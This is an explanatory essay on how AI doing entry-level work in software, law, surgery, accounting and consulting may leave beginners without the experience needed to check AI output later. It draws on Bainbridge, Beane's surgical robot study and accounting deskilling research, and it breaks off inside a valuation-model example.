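# Loss of beginner experience when AI does entry-level professional work

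## Bainbridge's warning and how professions train beginners

Professions such as software engineering, law, accounting and medicine train most of their experts on the job. A new programmer fixes small bugs, and a new lawyer drafts a memo that a partner will rewrite. Routine work like this, which is needed anyway and also teaches the beginner the trade, is a *formative task*. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, but employers still expect experienced people to check the results. Those people mostly learned to check the work by doing it themselves. The worry that their successors will lack the same grounding goes back at least to research on automated plants and aircraft in the early 1980s.

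The AI company Anthropic has studied its own staff, who use its model, Claude, for much of their work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half used Claude every day to find and fix errors in code. One said that tracking down a hard fault by hand means reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, "but this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer skips that reading. A senior engineer was fairly relaxed about this, having learned "the hard way" roughly what a right answer looks like, but thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

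*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that juniors had fallen from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. The company tripled in size within a year, so the number of juniors may well have risen even as their share fell. Jack Clark, a co-founder, explained the preference for very experienced recruits by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Anthropic also sells the AI tools in question, and outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic's case can illustrate the problem, but the company is unusual, so its figures are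 a poor basis for estimating the size of the problem elsewhere.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people left in charge of automated machinery. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and enough knowledge of the process to work out what has gone wrong. A short passage in the paper, headed "Long-term knowledge", discusses where that knowledge comes from.

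Bainbridge argues that operators who have figured out how to run a plant use their beliefs about how the process can behave to work out strategies for unusual situations. Those strategies can be no better than the beliefs behind them. This creates two difficulties for someone who only monitors the machine. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often (Bainbridge asks readers to think of a subject they once passed a school exam in and have ignored since). Second, this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked.

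Classroom teaching does not make up for missing practical experience. Trainees who are taught theory without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning. They will not remember much either, because they have not linked it to the points in the task where they would need it.

From this, Bainbridge concludes that the automated systems of 1983, which former manual operators were monitoring, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". The claim about retrieval explains only why the former manual operators would get rusty, while the claim about use and feedback explains why successors who have never run the plant would lack the skills to begin with. A plant could therefore run well for years after automation and then get into trouble as its first monitors retire.

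Bainbridge presented this as a concern, not a finding. Her sentence begins "There is some concern that", and she gives no citation for it and no data on operators who had never worked by hand. She bases it on general claims about memory and learning, which she argues for but does not test.

A law office is also quite unlike a control room. Much of Bainbridge's pessimism comes from time pressure. An operator may have minutes or seconds to act, and operators on manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge grants in her conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, and a lawyer with an afternoon to check a draft can look things up. But mistakes may be harder to notice in a law office, because a bad memo can read as smoothly as a good one, whereas a failing plant usually sets off an alarm.

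### How formative tasks teach

Bainbridge says that knowledge needs use, but says little about how a beginner comes to use it. The anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger answered that question with *legitimate peripheral participation*, in which a newcomer takes a real but minor part in a group's work and gradually takes on a more central one. Lave (1991), in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, illustrates the idea with Brigitte Jordan's fieldwork among Mayan midwives in Yucatán. A girl in a midwife's family sits in the corner during prenatal massages and overhears stories of difficult births. Later she runs errands and fetches supplies. After having a child of her own, she may come along to a birth and help support the woman in labour, and eventually she gives some of the massages herself. She takes over the workload "starting with the routine and tedious parts". She receives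 hardly any explicit lessons. Her mentor values the arrangement mainly because it saves time, so it resembles an early form of the training bargain, in which a beginner works for less than the work is worth and is taught in return.

Training in Yucatán is very different from training in an accountancy firm, though Lave names medicine and law among the modern occupations that still train people in an apprentice-like way. Fieldwork can show how people became competent, but not how much each errand contributed or whether a shorter route would have worked as well.

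Lave also describes a case in which routine work did not lead to skilled work. A study of butchers' apprentices in American supermarkets found that managers put them where they were most useful, at the meat-wrapping machine, which was in a different room from the experienced butchers who cut the meat. The apprentices were doing necessary work but not learning to cut meat. Routine work teaches beginners a trade only if they are near enough to the skilled part to see it and, in time, try it.

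Part of what a beginner picks up this way is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and contact with experts and find hard to write down. Its opposite is *codified knowledge*, which a textbook can teach. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His usual example was recognising a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. A security engineer in the Anthropic interviews gave a professional example, recalling that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", of the kind a talented junior might suggest. The engineer needed experience to see the danger. Because nobody can list tacit knowledge, it is easy to claim that any given chore teaches some. Researchers can test that claim only by comparing people who did the chore with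 people who did not.

According to research on expertise, much of it associated with the psychologist Anders Ericsson, time on the job is not enough to build deep skill. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, draws on this work to describe how learners build it by making earnest attempts at increasingly difficult problems and repeatedly correcting wrong assumptions against evidence. On this view, people learn through the struggle, so help is useful when it supports them through it but can stop the learning when it removes the struggle, even if the output is as good as ever. Ordinary jobs provide these conditions unevenly. A programmer quickly finds out whether a fix worked, while a junior lawyer relies on a partner having time to explain the changes to a memo.

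The tasks that suit beginners overlap with those that suit AI systems. Anthropic's engineers said they handed over work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and a sensible supervisor picks a newcomer's first assignments on much the same grounds. If this holds generally, AI will tend to take over beginners' work first. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where automating the easy parts of the job could make the hard parts harder. But AI is also taking on some work that people used to reserve for senior staff. Between February and August 2025, the share of Anthropic's internal coding sessions with Claude that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%.

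### Three distinctions

People who discuss this problem often confuse *deskilling*, which is losing a skill through lack of use, with *never-skilling*, which is failing to acquire it because a machine did the work during training. Both terms are used in medical education, and UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) defines them in nearly the same way. A radiologist who reads scans less well after five years of relying on software has been deskilled, while never-skilling describes a trainee who has always had the software and never learned to read a scan alone. The two need different evidence. A study that tests experienced doctors before and after they adopt a tool can detect only deskilling. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing beginners who trained with the tool to beginners who trained without it, and medicine still lacked direct causal evidence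 of that sort when Monnerat reviewed the question in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*.

Beginners can miss out on experience in two ways. The first is *loss of posts*, in which employers hire fewer of them. For example, a law firm that used to take twenty graduates a year might take eight because software now reviews the documents. The second is *loss of practice*, in which the firm still takes twenty, but they spend their days passing along drafts that the software wrote. The butchers' apprentices suffered loss of practice, although AI was not involved. Lovett makes the same distinction and notes that employment records can show only loss of posts. An occupation that hires plenty of beginners may still be training them badly, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

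The remaining distinction is whether a test measures *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does with the tool, or *unaided skill*, which is how well the same person does once it is taken away. A programmer who finishes an exercise quickly with an AI assistant but cannot explain the code has good assisted performance and poor unaided skill. An employer who sees only finished work can judge only assisted performance. For a lot of work that is arguably enough, because the tool will still be available tomorrow. It is least likely to be enough for *checking*, which means judging whether AI output is right and finding out what is wrong with it, because the person checking is supposed to contribute something that the tool did not.

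### What has to be true for the warning to apply

Bainbridge's argument applies to a profession only if the tasks AI takes over taught beginners something, beginners can't learn it another way, and the work will still need human checkers by the time today's beginners would have become experts. Each condition can hold partly, and each can hold for surgeons but not for accountants. Lovett sets out similar conditions for a wider theory about whole professions, and calls the decline of a profession's expertise a prediction, not something anyone has yet observed.

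A fair amount of junior work may have taught beginners little. Wrapping meat, for example, did not teach anyone to cut it. Other tasks may have taught skills that no longer matter. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, until newer programming languages automated it. One engineer at Anthropic remarked that most of the profession lost its deep understanding of memory as a result. Another was glad to have learned such low-level operations but saw little importance in still doing them. Bainbridge's warning applies to tasks that taught something a checker needs, such as a sense of how systems break.

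Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers reject that idea, having them practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training because they give operators the least practice.

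AI may itself be one of the alternative ways to train beginners. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought that they now got better answers and learned faster. This is one person's impression, and juniors who work faster with Claude could easily seem to be learning faster. Still, Bainbridge's argument doesn't rule out learning this way. It holds that skill develops through use and feedback, but the feedback doesn't have to come from a colleague, and the exercise doesn't have to be of value to a customer.

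The third condition is the most disputed. Uwe Friedrichsen, who applied Bainbridge's paper to AI agents and named this part of it the "next-generation dilemma", thinks human checkers will remain necessary because language models are unlikely ever to work without error. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, he dismisses forecasts to the contrary as self-interested. That seems too quick. He concedes in a footnote that human programmers make errors too, so perfection cannot be the standard. A human checker is worth having as long as they catch enough of the remaining errors at a reasonable cost, and better models and automatic checks could both reduce the value of human checking. Bainbridge argued that if a computer has the job because human judgment is not adequate to it, then a person asked to monitor its decisions "has been given an impossible task".

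For now, employers act as though experience counts. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that whether a research overview from Claude has any real value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. According to Lovett, people can learn to spot incoherent or implausible output just by working with AI systems, but recognising a plausible answer that is wrong for a particular patient or market takes deep knowledge of the field. Some evidence points the other way. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation. If people can acquire good judgment about code without writing much of it, the loss of formative tasks matters much less than Bainbridge's reasoning suggests.

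This condition is especially hard to assess because the experienced people whom firms can hire today learned their trade in jobs that other firms offered five to twenty years ago. Lovett estimates that if employers began cutting entry-level jobs in 2023, the shortage of experts would appear between about 2030 and 2045. Whether the shortage matters will depend on how much checking AI systems still need then.

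## Surgical trainees and the operating robot

Surgical trainees were losing practice well before generative AI, because of a robot that makes no decisions. The da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, has four arms that hold instruments inside the patient, and a surgeon steers them from a console about 15 feet away. Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT, spent two years studying how residents (doctors training to be surgeons) learned to operate with it. He reported the results in *Shadow Learning* (2018), which *Administrative Science Quarterly* printed in 2019.

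Beane watched robotic and open operations at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and residents at 13 other leading American teaching hospitals. The senior surgeons considered these residents either high-performing or average, so he could ask what the better ones had done differently. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reproduced in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he counts 94 operations and 478 hours of observation, but in an earlier essay, Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), he gives close to a thousand hours. He wanted to see best practice, so he looked mainly at urology, where surgeons had the most experience with the da Vinci.

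### How the surgeon stopped needing help

In open surgery, the senior surgeon, called the attending, needs the resident because most procedures take four hands, as Beane explained in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, an excerpt from his book *The Skill Code* (2024), describes a resident he calls Kristen helping to remove a prostate. She makes the incision and clamps back the tissue before the attending arrives. For most of the operation they both have their hands in the patient, with Kristen leading under his guidance, and he lets her try a little of the delicate dissection around the nerves. She then closes the wound, and a more junior resident looks on and does the last stitches. Lave's midwives learned in much the same way.

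Six months later, Kristen is at a robotic version of the same operation. The attending attaches the robot's arms to the patient and sits down at the console. The arms hold tissue aside, which used to be the resident's job, so the attending can do the whole procedure himself. The resident either watches from a second console or stands at the bedside, clearing away smoke and fluid.

In open surgery, the attending needed the resident's help, so he accepted her slower work in return. That exchange has broken down at the robot's console, where he no longer needs her help and gives up speed by letting her operate. Beane once watched an expert take ten minutes to remove lymph nodes that might have been cancerous, and on another day watched a resident struggle with the same task for forty. The patient spends the extra half hour under anaesthetic, and the attending is accountable for any mistakes.

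The practice that residents did get was also worse. Beane (2018), in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, describes attendings who "helicopter taught", constantly correcting the resident in front of the whole team and sometimes taking back control. A resident who makes a mistake in open surgery usually carries on working, but one resident told Beane that at the robot you are left to think about what you did wrong "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

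At the sites Beane studied, residents generally spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic procedures than in open ones. Beane writes in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020) that a resident named Kristen would be lucky to get more than 15 minutes of a four-hour operation, or about 6%. Some residents got only five or ten minutes, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, which summarises his interview with *Wired*.

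Beane is vaguer about how many residents became competent anyway. He writes of "only a minority" in the published paper and "only a very few" in his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*. In the *Wired* interview he estimated one in five at most, even at top institutions. All the residents could legally perform robotic surgery once they finished their residencies. In Kristen's first job after training, a robotic operation that should have taken three hours took seven, and the patient lost about ten times as much blood as in her mentor's hands. That is a single case from a popular book, and the typical graduate may have done better.

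### Shadow learning

Beane calls what the successful residents did *shadow learning*, because they did it out of sight and against the norms of their training. Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, by finding research projects or mentors that would get them near a robot. They neglected their general training to do so, although most were heading for jobs that required it. This neglect could also leave them unprepared for an emergency during robotic surgery. If a surgeon nicks a vein, the team may have to detach the robot quickly, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand.

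Other residents rehearsed on simulators and with recordings. One watched an hour-long video of a procedure perhaps 200 times. Residents were expected to learn in live operations, so they had to find time for this themselves. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so they had to stay into the evening until an operating room was empty. A resident who became fluent with the controls could impress an attending enough to get more time on live cases. But surgeons tended to publish videos of operations that had gone well, and some told Beane that simulators included too few of the ways one problem leads to another. Residents could therefore rehearse the standard procedure many times and still get little practice in recovering from mistakes.

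The remaining route was to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked under star surgeons who were in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated into departments where the attendings were less skilled with the robot than the residents' own teachers. These attendings were less likely to notice flaws in a resident's work, and some asked the resident for advice. The residents were often nervous, but Beane thinks this struggle was what taught them. The lack of supervision also exposed patients to risks that the hospital rules were meant to limit.

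Hospitals did not punish any of this, but it put other residents at a disadvantage. Attendings gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, so those who started ahead pulled further ahead. To that extent, shadow learning affected who got the scarce practice but did little to increase the total. It is also hard to know how much the three practices contributed to residents' success. The residents who sought out extra practice may have been unusually able or determined, and some of them might have succeeded without it.

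### What the console logs show

The da Vinci records who is using the controls, so researchers can now measure what Beane had to estimate. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 lung operations at an Ohio State University hospital. Every operating room had two consoles. Before sitting at one, trainees had to pass a 13-module simulator course and assist at ten operations from the bedside. Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, did only 23% of the operating, measured by time spent using the instruments, and junior trainees did 2%. The seniors did more than half of the operation in 6 of their 42 cases. They did 42% of the work of dividing a ligament, a fairly simple step, and 14% of the work of dissecting the pulmonary artery, which is much riskier.

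These figures probably make training look somewhat worse than it is. Half of the eight senior trainees were acute care surgeons on an elective rotation, and the attendings may have trusted them with less. The researchers also left out a simpler type of lung operation that is more accessible to trainees. Some of the authors work for Intuitive.

Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, found much more participation at a community hospital programme in Ohio. In 66 operations, the median resident did between 51% and 75% of the case according to the console log, although residents had guessed 26–50%. Senior residents did 58 of those operations, and juniors typically did no more than a quarter of the case. Hernia repair was the most common procedure. Residents also chose which cases to report, and may have preferred those where they had done more.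 Even so, trainees at some hospitals clearly do get to operate with the robot. Beane himself had noticed that mid-tier hospitals put less pressure on surgeons to finish quickly, which made it more acceptable to hand over the controls.

A second console is the obvious technical remedy, since it lets the attending pass control to a trainee and take it back at once. Beane saw no notable increase in residents' operating time in hospitals that had one. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 12 studies, is more positive. In a comparison of robotic hysterectomies by Leon and colleagues, trainees had a median of 54 minutes at the controls with two consoles and 39 with one, though takeovers were also more frequent with two. The only randomised trial in the review had medical students tie knots in a laboratory and found no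 significant difference in speed. *Comparing Single and Dual Console Systems in the Robotic Surgical Training*, a small survey of American gynaecology programmes with a low response rate, found that training was comparable with and without the second console. A second console makes handing over easier, but it is expensive and the attending still doesn't need the trainee's help.

How a programme organises the handover may matter more. Williams and colleagues divided robotic prostate removal into 13 steps for trainees to master in turn. Trainees did over three quarters of the steps in 31% of 126 operations, and complications and console time did not differ significantly from those in specialist-led cases. Guo and colleagues likewise found no link between the trainee's share of the work and operating time or cost, though blood loss was slightly higher. Attendings may therefore overestimate how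 much letting a trainee operate slows or worsens an operation. But they presumably hand over the easier cases and steps, which would hide some of the effect.

Most curricula control when residents may start operating but do little to ensure they then get enough practice. At the academic centre described in *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery*, residents must complete two online modules, score at least 90% on a simulator module and assist at five robotic operations before they can use the console. American urology guidelines go further and recommend at least 20 robotic cases, with console time for a key part of the procedure in at least 10, according to AUANews' *A Call for Improved Standardization in Urologic Residency Robotics Curricula*. In the UK and Ireland, more than 70% of surgical trainees have no access to robotic training, according to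 *Training the trainees in robotic surgery*.

Some of the shortage may be temporary. The Dutch study *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents* reports that hospitals sometimes exclude residents while senior staff are still learning to use the robot. This probably explains little of what Beane saw, since he had picked the specialty that had used the robot longest.

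The robot is one of several reasons that residents operate less. Guo and colleagues cite records from American veterans' hospitals in which the independence of general surgery trainees fell by up to 75% over two decades. In thoracic surgery, residents were the main surgeon in 3.7% of operations in 2004 and 0.5% by 2019. Limits on residents' working hours also reduced the number of operations they could attend. Beane's comparison partly accounts for these other causes, because a general decline should affect open surgery too, and he found a large gap between open and robotic operations.

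### From the console to the desk

In *The Skill Code*, Beane argues that people build skill through challenge, complexity and connection, which roughly mean working near the limit of their ability, engaging with the whole job and bonding with an expert. He thinks new technology is damaging these conditions in more than twenty other occupations, "almost every time". Fieldwork in a few organisations per occupation is limited evidence for such a sweeping claim. Bomb disposal, one of the occupations on his list, is a useful exception.

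Beane described bomb disposal training in a TED talk, transcribed by Amara. Senior technicians used to walk up to a bomb while the junior officer stayed hundreds of feet away. Now the two sit side by side in a bomb-proof truck, watching the same video, and the senior talks the junior through steering a robot. Beane says trainees learn better this way than before. The bomb robot removed the danger that had kept beginners away from the work, whereas surgeons using the da Vinci no longer need a trainee's help. A machine's effect on training seems to depend on whether it makes involving a beginner more or less worthwhile.

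Software that drafts memos puts a law partner in a position more like that of a surgeon using the da Vinci robot. The partner used to need a junior to write the first draft and now has to make time to let one try. But juniors can practise much more safely than surgical residents, because they can write a memo that nobody needs and compare it with the software's version, while a resident can only operate on patients who need surgery. A bad memo wastes some salary and perhaps an hour of the partner's time.

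The skill at risk is also different. Beane's residents were failing to learn robotic surgery, but they could still learn the older technique in open operations. However, he found that the curriculum often left too little time for both, and some residents mastered neither. A junior who relies on AI for research and drafting may never learn to do that work without it.

The robot also leaves all the judgment to the surgeon. An attending at the console still decides where to cut and so stays in practice, while a partner who accepts a machine's analysis may get out of practice. The da Vinci doesn't make up for a beginner's lack of skill either. When Kristen struggled in her first job, the staff around her could see the delay and the bleeding. By contrast, a junior analyst with a capable AI system can hand in a good report without understanding it.

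## Accountants, analysts and consultants whose software does the reasoning

Accountants used software that did part of their reasoning long before language models arrived, so researchers can study how years of using it affected their skills. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account. It examines a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, using the pseudonym AccComp for the firm and invented names for its staff. The researchers came across the loss of skills in November 2016 while interviewing staff about automation in general, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that a program had until recently done for them.

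### Seven years of automatic depreciation

The task was fixed asset accounting, which means keeping track of the buildings, vehicles and machines a client owns and how much value they lose each year. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and expects to use it for ten years. The client might write off €10,000 a year in its own accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct €25,000 in the first year. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, track it over the years, and do the same for every other asset. If nobody does, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on which figures belong on the tax forms, so accountants learn this mostly from experience.

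AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program that the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst worked out the depreciation, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports that looked like the official tax form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask, and one accountant, Mary, recalled simply pasting these into her replies.

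The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, and the firm took sensible precautions. FAMSyst could show the logic behind its figures. One accountant, the "key user", attended outside courses and passed the lessons on to the rest of the team. But the others rarely opened the explanations, and Amy often tuned out during the internal training because the program handled the rules.

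Sue had long experience with fixed assets but became unsure how to do the task without FAMSyst, which is deskilling. Amy and Mary had started in the department around the time the program arrived. They knew the standard depreciation cases but had never learned the finer points, so their case is closer to never-skilling.

Nobody noticed the loss of skill for seven years because FAMSyst was reliable and the tax office's questions, once routine, nearly stopped. Managers saw the same people getting more done. They did not test anyone's knowledge of fixed assets, and they encouraged outside training but did not require it. Even in hindsight, Sue maintained that "there was no danger, because [FAMSyst] worked".

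The problem came to light only after AccComp stopped using FAMSyst. In 2015 the firm decided to move everything onto one central system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between book and tax depreciation, because the accountants hadn't known that FAMSyst had been doing this for them. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to correct the figures, and one accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

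The accountants then relearned the task by studying old client records and the FAMSyst manual, and by using exported spreadsheets to work out how the program had calculated its numbers. Managers made training compulsory. The team leader remembered the period as "excruciating", but skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills in this way, and the researchers had to reconstruct the decline from their memories. It is also unclear how much harm the software did. FAMSyst apparently got everything right, and the clients' accounts would presumably have stayed in order if the managers had kept it, so Sue has a point. But the accountants' job included checking the reports, and by the end they could not have done it. AccComp was lucky that the program was so good. A firm whose staff check a language model's work as loosely can expect some wrong answers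 to get through.

### Auditors with more and less help from software

Auditing allows a rough comparison of how staff do with more or less help from software, which a case study of one firm can't provide. The big firms have their own audit support systems, and some of these leave much more to the auditor than others. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three major international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without using their firm's system. Auditors whose usual system gave them little support listed more of the relevant risks. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, report that the auditors had about six years' experience on average and describe the group with the more restrictive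 software as performing "much worse".

That test is unusually relevant because the people in it worked unaided and were well past their first year. But the firms surely differed in more than their software. They may have hired different people or trained them differently, and a firm worried about weak staff might choose stricter software. A similar comparison of two firms by Stuart and Prawitt, which Arnold and colleagues also describe, partly addresses this problem. Auditors from the more formalised firm did as well as the others on two simple tasks but significantly worse on two complex ones. If that firm had simply hired weaker people, they should have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to show a difference.

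An experiment by McCall and colleagues avoids the problem of differences in who works where. One group of management accountants learned with a computerised system that made information easy to find, while another searched through printed materials. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) summarises the results. The accountants with the system did better on projects while they could use it. Several weeks later, when neither group could consult any materials, they remembered significantly less than the other group and performed worse.

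Beginners may not realise this is happening to them. At an audit firm that Dowling and Leech studied later, new auditors felt that the software made them better than their predecessors, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the new auditors could manage without it. In a study by Stensjö, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Axelsen (2012) argued from interviews, in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, that auditors know less the more they depend on such software and the longer they use it. Senior staff have probably always complained about juniors, though, so the tests deserve more weight than the interviews.

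### Why beginners are more at risk

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance* in 1998, after professional firms had largely given up on an earlier generation of AI known as expert systems. The theory concerns what happens when a person defers to a system while making a decision, starting with why people rely on the system at all. An experienced accountant considers whether the task is hard enough to need help, how familiar the system is, and whether it reasons roughly as the accountant would. But for beginners, relying on the system is the only feasible way to get the task done, as Sutton, Arnold and Holt point out in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (2018).

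Beginners are also less able to use the system well. Its answer depends partly on information the user collects and interprets, and a beginner may collect the wrong information or misinterpret it. The beginner also doesn't know enough to judge whether the answer is reasonable. The theory therefore predicts that software with expert knowledge will improve an expert's decisions but can make a beginner's worse.

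Some experiments fit this prediction. In a study of insolvency practitioners, an intelligent system made novices overreact and increased their bias, while experts used its advice to moderate biases they already had. Seow asked novices to assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against fraud and error. Those whose software led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that weren't on the list than those who had to explore for themselves. Psychologists call this an omission error. It is a form of *automation bias*, though that term is usually understood to mean errors of commission, in which people accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong.

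The theory predicts that even experts will stop practising if they let a reliable system take over, and will eventually face the same risks as novices. Sutton and colleagues cite AccComp as an example. They also predict that a profession that relies heavily on such systems will stop developing new knowledge, but they concede that this is very hard to test. Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than the accounting studies. For instance, they cite work on internet search as showing that the brain's memory areas are physically shrinking, but the 2011 paper they rely on reported memory experiments, not brain scans.

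Better software can reduce the problem. Arnold and colleagues had 67 novice accountants work through six re-enacted client cases with a decision system in three-day training sessions. Some saw information grouped the way experts group it, and some received explanations automatically instead of having to ask. Each change brought the novices' understanding of how the information fits together closer to that of experts. The automatic explanations seem especially promising, because AccComp's accountants could look up explanations for seven years and hardly did. But every participant used some version of the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned more than they would have without the system.

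### Consultants who borrowed a skill

Audit software guides people through a job they are at least training to do, while generative AI also lets them do someone else's job. Rousse and Scapini, who follow an accountant learning to build AI-assisted business systems, observe that novices and non-specialists can now produce work that used to require a long apprenticeship. Boston Consulting Group let researchers measure this with its own staff.

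In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (2024) gave more than 480 consultants at one firm short data science tasks outside their normal work, such as writing code to clean and merge two datasets. Only some of the consultants could use ChatGPT. The firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark. On the coding task, consultants with ChatGPT reached 86% of the data scientists' average score, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it.

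The researchers then tested the consultants without the tool. Those who had used ChatGPT showed no sign of having learned the skill. The paper's title compares the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is worn.

This is good evidence that assisted performance can rise a great deal without any learning, but it doesn't show that AI prevented learning. The tasks were too short for most people to learn to program by any method. The consultants also had little reason to try, since they were not going to become data scientists. An experiment with programmers, described in the next section, is a better test because its participants needed to understand a new tool.

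A firm may be happy for a consultant who needs a dataset cleaned once a year to use AI rather than learn the skill. But the consultant may struggle to tell whether the result is right. A data scientist who reads the code might notice that a merge silently dropped a tenth of the customers, which the consultant could miss because the table looks tidy.

### What first-year analysts did, and what has changed

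In investment banking, a first-year analyst typically builds spreadsheet models of companies, collects figures on similar companies and puts the results into slides. A junior auditor matches invoices and bank statements to entries in the client's books and asks about whatever doesn't fit. A junior consultant gathers and cleans data, takes notes in interviews and makes many slides. Much of this work is tedious, and some tasks teach more than others. Aligning text boxes on a slide teaches little, but reconciling accounts teaches more because every mismatch has a cause that the junior has to find.

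By 2025, firms were saying that AI could do a good part of entry-level work. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said that January that AI could draft 95% of the prospectus for a stock market listing in minutes, work that might have taken six people two weeks, according to the *Financial Times*. Bloomberg reported in June that McKinsey's consultants were using the firm's own AI system, Lilli, to make slides and draft proposals, and in October that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its AI to build financial models. The OpenAI project shows where the company thought the technology was heading, but it is little evidence of how much work banks had already given to AI.

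The plans for junior staff go further. Jenn Kosar, a PwC partner who leads its work on AI assurance, told Business Insider in 2025 that new hires would within three years be doing what managers did then, because they would be overseeing AI as it performed routine audit tasks. Today's managers did those tasks themselves first. Business Insider also reported on an internal presentation in which PwC planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third by 2028. Large accounting firms have been moving junior work to cheaper countries as well, so even a cut of that size would not measure the effect of AI. (Economy-wide hiring records, which a later section covers, have a similar problem.)

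Measured changes have been smaller. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of accountants with records from small and medium-sized businesses. Accountants who used AI spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and more on tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. They also finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Accountants who chose to use AI may have been more efficient anyway. A shift of 8.5% still leaves plenty of routine work, at least in firms of that size at that date. AI has improved a lot since then, so firms could probably hand over more of that work now.

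The announcements and these measurements don't establish whether juniors are learning less, which depends on the tasks they stop doing. Auditors may lose nothing by no longer typing in invoices, but they lose practice at an auditor's main job if they no longer investigate why an invoice doesn't match.

### Checking a valuation model

A model of what a company is worth shows what an analyst might pick up from building one. In a discounted cash flow model, the analyst forecasts the cash the company will have left after costs, taxes and investment for perhaps five years. A single figure, the *terminal value*, stands for all the years after that. The analyst then reduces these amounts to today's value, because money that arrives later is worth less. A common formula for the terminal value is

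terminal value = final-year cash flow × (1 + *g*) / (*r* − *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate from then on and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require.

Suppose an AI system builds such a model. The forecast cash flows are $80, $85, $90, $95 and $100 million, with *r* at 9% and *g* at 3%. The terminal value is then about $1,717 million at the end of year five, or $1,116 million today. The five forecast years add only $347 million, for a total of about $1,462 million. The terminal value, a single line of the spreadsheet, therefore makes up roughly three quarters of the company's value.

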